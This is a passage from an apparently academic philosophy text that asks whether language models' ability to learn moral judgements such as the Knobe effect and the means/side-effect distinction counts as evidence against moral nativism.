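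In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz gives a very different account. He thinks that having a moral attitude to stealing means being disposed to feel guilt or shame for stealing, and anger or another emotion of blame when somebody else steals. On this account, a model with no feelings can't have such an attitude, however well it judges new cases. Hills would ask whether the model grasps the reasons for its verdicts, and Haas and colleagues whether it bases them on morally relevant considerations. The disagreement also affects test results, as MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a series of benchmarks that each define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do.

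Prinz's position is awkward for the natural-experiment argument because he opposes nativism. He counts a trait as innate if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it, and he thinks morality fails this test. He describes two ways an animal can do something that isn't innate. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to play toy pianos by drawing on their general ability to learn from rewards. Fleas in a flea circus seem to play catch because the trainer has coated the ball in a chemical that they instinctively push away, a reaction that evolved for something else.

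If human morality is like the fleas' game, and people build it out of emotions that evolved for other purposes, then a language model is a poor stand-in for a person because it has no such emotions. A model that learned moral verdicts would be more like the pigeon, and would show only that there is another way to learn them. Prinz's readers could therefore accept that morality isn't innate while denying that language models are any evidence for this.

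The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that no version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is persuasive for moral cognition, because adults organise the environment in which children learn. If Sterelny is right, a successful model would refute an argument that nativists don't need, because they could still rely on evidence from infants or on similarities between cultures. The natural-experiment argument is strongest against someone like Mikhail, who claims that ordinary experience is too poor to teach a particular distinction.

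### The Knobe effect and the three conclusions

The Knobe effect, people's tendency to call harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones, shows how the requirements differ in practice.

| Conclusion | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The human pattern in unseen stories | Tuned models show it in less famous stories from published research |
| Learnability | The same sensitivity to the facts as people, from text alone | One average gap, weak or absent in base models |
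| Development | The same result under a child's learning conditions | None from these models |

The evidence for recovery is fairly good. Raimondi and colleagues found the effect in models using stories much less famous than the one about the chairman, though the models may have read some of these too. The models had also been tuned, so the result doesn't show that text alone was enough.

A difference between two averages is not enough to show that an intuition can be learned. Writers probably have more reason to put "intentionally" next to "harmed" than next to "helped", since readers usually assume that help is deliberate. A model that had only learned which words occur together could then show the Knobe effect without responding to harm at all. A better test would describe the harm in neutral words, for instance that Bill's gadget gives off a gas and that infants who inhale it stop breathing.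 Researchers could also vary whether Bill regrets the outcome and how certain he was of it, and compare the size of each effect in people and models.

To support a claim about development, researchers would have to train a model on roughly the language that children hear and give it only the kind of correction that children get. If the model then showed the effect, that would make it plausible that children learn the effect in the same way. Researchers would still need evidence from children to show that they do.

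If better tests confirmed that base models lack the effect and that tuning creates it, the argument as it stands would fail for this intuition, because one of its premises is that models learn about right and wrong from text. An advocate could amend it to conclude that text and correction together are enough, since examples and ratings written by people are also culture in Heyes's sense, and children get plenty of correction too.

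How much a Knobe effect produced by tuning would show depends on what the tuning taught. If the examples included verdicts about who did what on purpose, people with the intuition had more or less supplied it to the model directly. If the tuning only taught the model to treat harm as serious, and the Knobe effect still followed, the result would be much more interesting, because it would suggest that the effect is a by-product of disapproving of harm. Neither evolution nor culture would then have had to supply it separately. Researchers could investigate this by tuning copies of one base model with and without examples about harm.

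### Arguing from what models fail to learn

A model's failure to learn something can look like evidence that it is innate in humans. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) suggests that neural networks can help linguists concentrate on the features of language that need an innate explanation. If a network learns one rule easily and never learns another, the second looks like a better candidate for innateness.

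In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) make the bolder inference that language models learn just as we would expect if they lacked human innate biases. They say that models need vastly more data than infants do, and learn many "impossible" languages about as easily as real ones. An impossible language has a structure that, according to many linguists, no human language could have. Researchers can create one by, for example, reversing part of every English sentence.

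A 2024 study by Julie Kallini and colleagues found that models learned ordinary English more efficiently than impossible versions of it. Bowers and Mitchell reply that the hardest versions to learn shuffled the words at random, or in a different order for each sentence length, and that the models learned several other impossible versions almost as easily as English.

The moral version of this inference might start from the experiment by Nie and colleagues, in which people found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Someone could conclude that the distinction can't be learned from text, so it must come from evolution.

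A model's failure to learn the distinction doesn't show that the distinction is innate in people. By Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, a failure shows that people need some innate advantage only if the model had every other advantage people have. A text-only model has never been pushed, or seen the face of someone who has just been used. If people learn the distinction from experiences like these, it isn't innate, and a model that has only read about such experiences might still miss it.

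A model may also do badly on a test despite having learned the relevant sensitivity from text, because of an awkward answer format, a habit of answering "no" or later tuning. A low score on one test therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks an intuition, and this has to be established before anyone can ask why the model lacks it.

A real gap in what a model has learned may reflect the training method. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe networks trained to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, whereas people use one based on sentence structure. Years later, other researchers trained models on the same data with a different objective, and these models learned the structural rule. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the first result that the data were too poor. Futrell and Mahowald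 warn against treating the present limits of language models as limits in principle, and Millière says that negative results are far harder to establish than positive ones.

A negative inference would be more persuasive if many kinds of learner, with richer experience and suitable tests, all understood the facts of the stories and still ignored the same feature. The evidence from impossible languages is also better than a plain failure in one way, because it concerns something that models succeed in learning, and problems with answer formats could not explain that success.

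Researchers could similarly test an impossible morality by training a model on writing from an invented society that condemns killing as a side effect more than killing as a means. If the model learned this as easily as the usual pattern, it evidently had no built-in preference for ours, which would strengthen the case for learnability. But a learner that accepts any morality can't explain why so many societies have similar ones. For instance, a model that learns the usual order of the three trolley cases from text doesn't show why Awad and colleagues found that order in every country. This similarity need not come from an innate moral faculty. Prinz observes that most cultures also have fire, weapons and marriage, since people everywhere face similar problems with similar minds.

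### What published conclusions would need

Yuhan Fu makes the clearest argument from language models against moral nativism. Fu gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, the standard trolley problem, a case of plagiarism, and a story about a kindergarten teacher with one sweet for six children. Fu also looked at OpenAI's published comparison of how two versions of GPT-4 answered a harmful request. Fu concludes from the answers that a learner can acquire moral norms without an innate faculty specific to morality.

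A few conversations can't establish this claim about learnability. ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and listed theories about it, but Fu accepts that this may be mere association. The story about the sweet is a better test. Fu framed it like a trolley problem, with one child in one room and five in another, and the model recommended fairness instead of giving the stock answer. But Fu did not vary the features of the stories systematically or compare the answers with people's. Fu also thinks the model needed human feedback in addition to text, because the earlier version of GPT-4 answered the harmful request without making any moral judgement.

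Fu goes further in the thesis's abstract, claiming that the performance of language models "further refutes the domain-specificity of moral cognition". If this means human moral cognition, the argument needs the developmental conclusion. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues showed that people can pick up the scope of a rule by statistical learning, but Fu objects that this isn't enough to show that people's moral judgements come from such learning. The same objection applies to evidence from ChatGPT, which by Fu's own account learns very differently from a child.

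People could easily use some conclusions from research on the inside of models in the same way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) concludes that models develop structured moral representations "from distributional statistics alone", that is, from patterns in how people use words. In OLMo models, each of six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, had its own pattern of activations, though the six patterns shared a component. The researchers found no sign that the patterns fell into the two groups that moral psychologists propose, concerns about individuals and concerns that bind groups together.

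The study supports the view that models can learn some moral structure from text, which counts against anyone who thinks text contains none. It supports less strongly the claim that models acquire the human structure. If people's moral concerns do fall into those two groups, the models differed from people. If they don't, the psychologists' theory needs correcting, and it is unclear what the models should have matched. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites another study in which researchers could read the foundations from a model's activations, and takes it to suggest that models can form moral abstractions without explicit moral teaching. This also concerns what models can learn, and the argument still needs evidence that the model's verdicts depend on those abstractions as people's do.

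### Whether an opinion predictor would be enough

An advocate of the natural-experiment argument could reply that all this care is unnecessary. Mikhail says that experience is too poor to teach the distinction between means and side effects, so the dispute with him is about information. If an opinion predictor using only general learning methods forecast people's verdicts on every new case, with the right component effects and interactions, the text it learned from must have contained enough information to determine the distinction. It would not matter whether the model itself condemns the porter. A child who worked out the same pattern would only have to adopt it, and children adopt local norms all the time.

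Much of this reply is right. Such a predictor would refute the claim that no amount of evidence could teach the distinction between means and side effects, and refuting that claim doesn't require showing that the model has an intuition. But the reply doesn't support arguments from familiar verdicts. A model that agrees with people on the switch and footbridge cases but ignores means and side effects elsewhere hasn't learned the distinction, so it is no evidence that the distinction could be learned from the model's training data.

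The reply also moves too quickly from predicting a response to explaining where it comes from. A language model can predict that people will gag at the smell of rotting meat, and that a burn on the hand will hurt more than a light scratch. It can probably do so even for meats and burns that nobody has described before. Nobody would infer from this that pain comes from culture. People wrote about pain because they felt it, and they would have done so whether or not the response was innate. Accurate predictions of moral disapproval are equally compatible with an innate origin and a cultural one.

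Children's readiness to adopt norms doesn't close the gap between learning what people condemn and coming to disapprove of it, because that readiness is part of what nativists such as Haidt and Joseph want to explain. A child born without any readiness to approve or disapprove might learn exactly what the neighbours condemn and still not mind doing it, just as a child can work out who bows to whom without caring whether they bow. A model that predicts people's opinions might likewise learn what they condemn without disapproving of it, so its success can't count against Haidt and Joseph.

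A model that had the intuition in the functional sense would be better evidence, because it would show that text can pass on a disposition to judge as well as information about other people's judgements. But it would still leave open where the intuition first came from, because the people who wrote the text had evolved. Culture could be enough to give an intuition to a new learner even if evolution gave it to the people who first expressed it. To rule that out, researchers would need writing by people with no evolved moral responses, and there isn't any.
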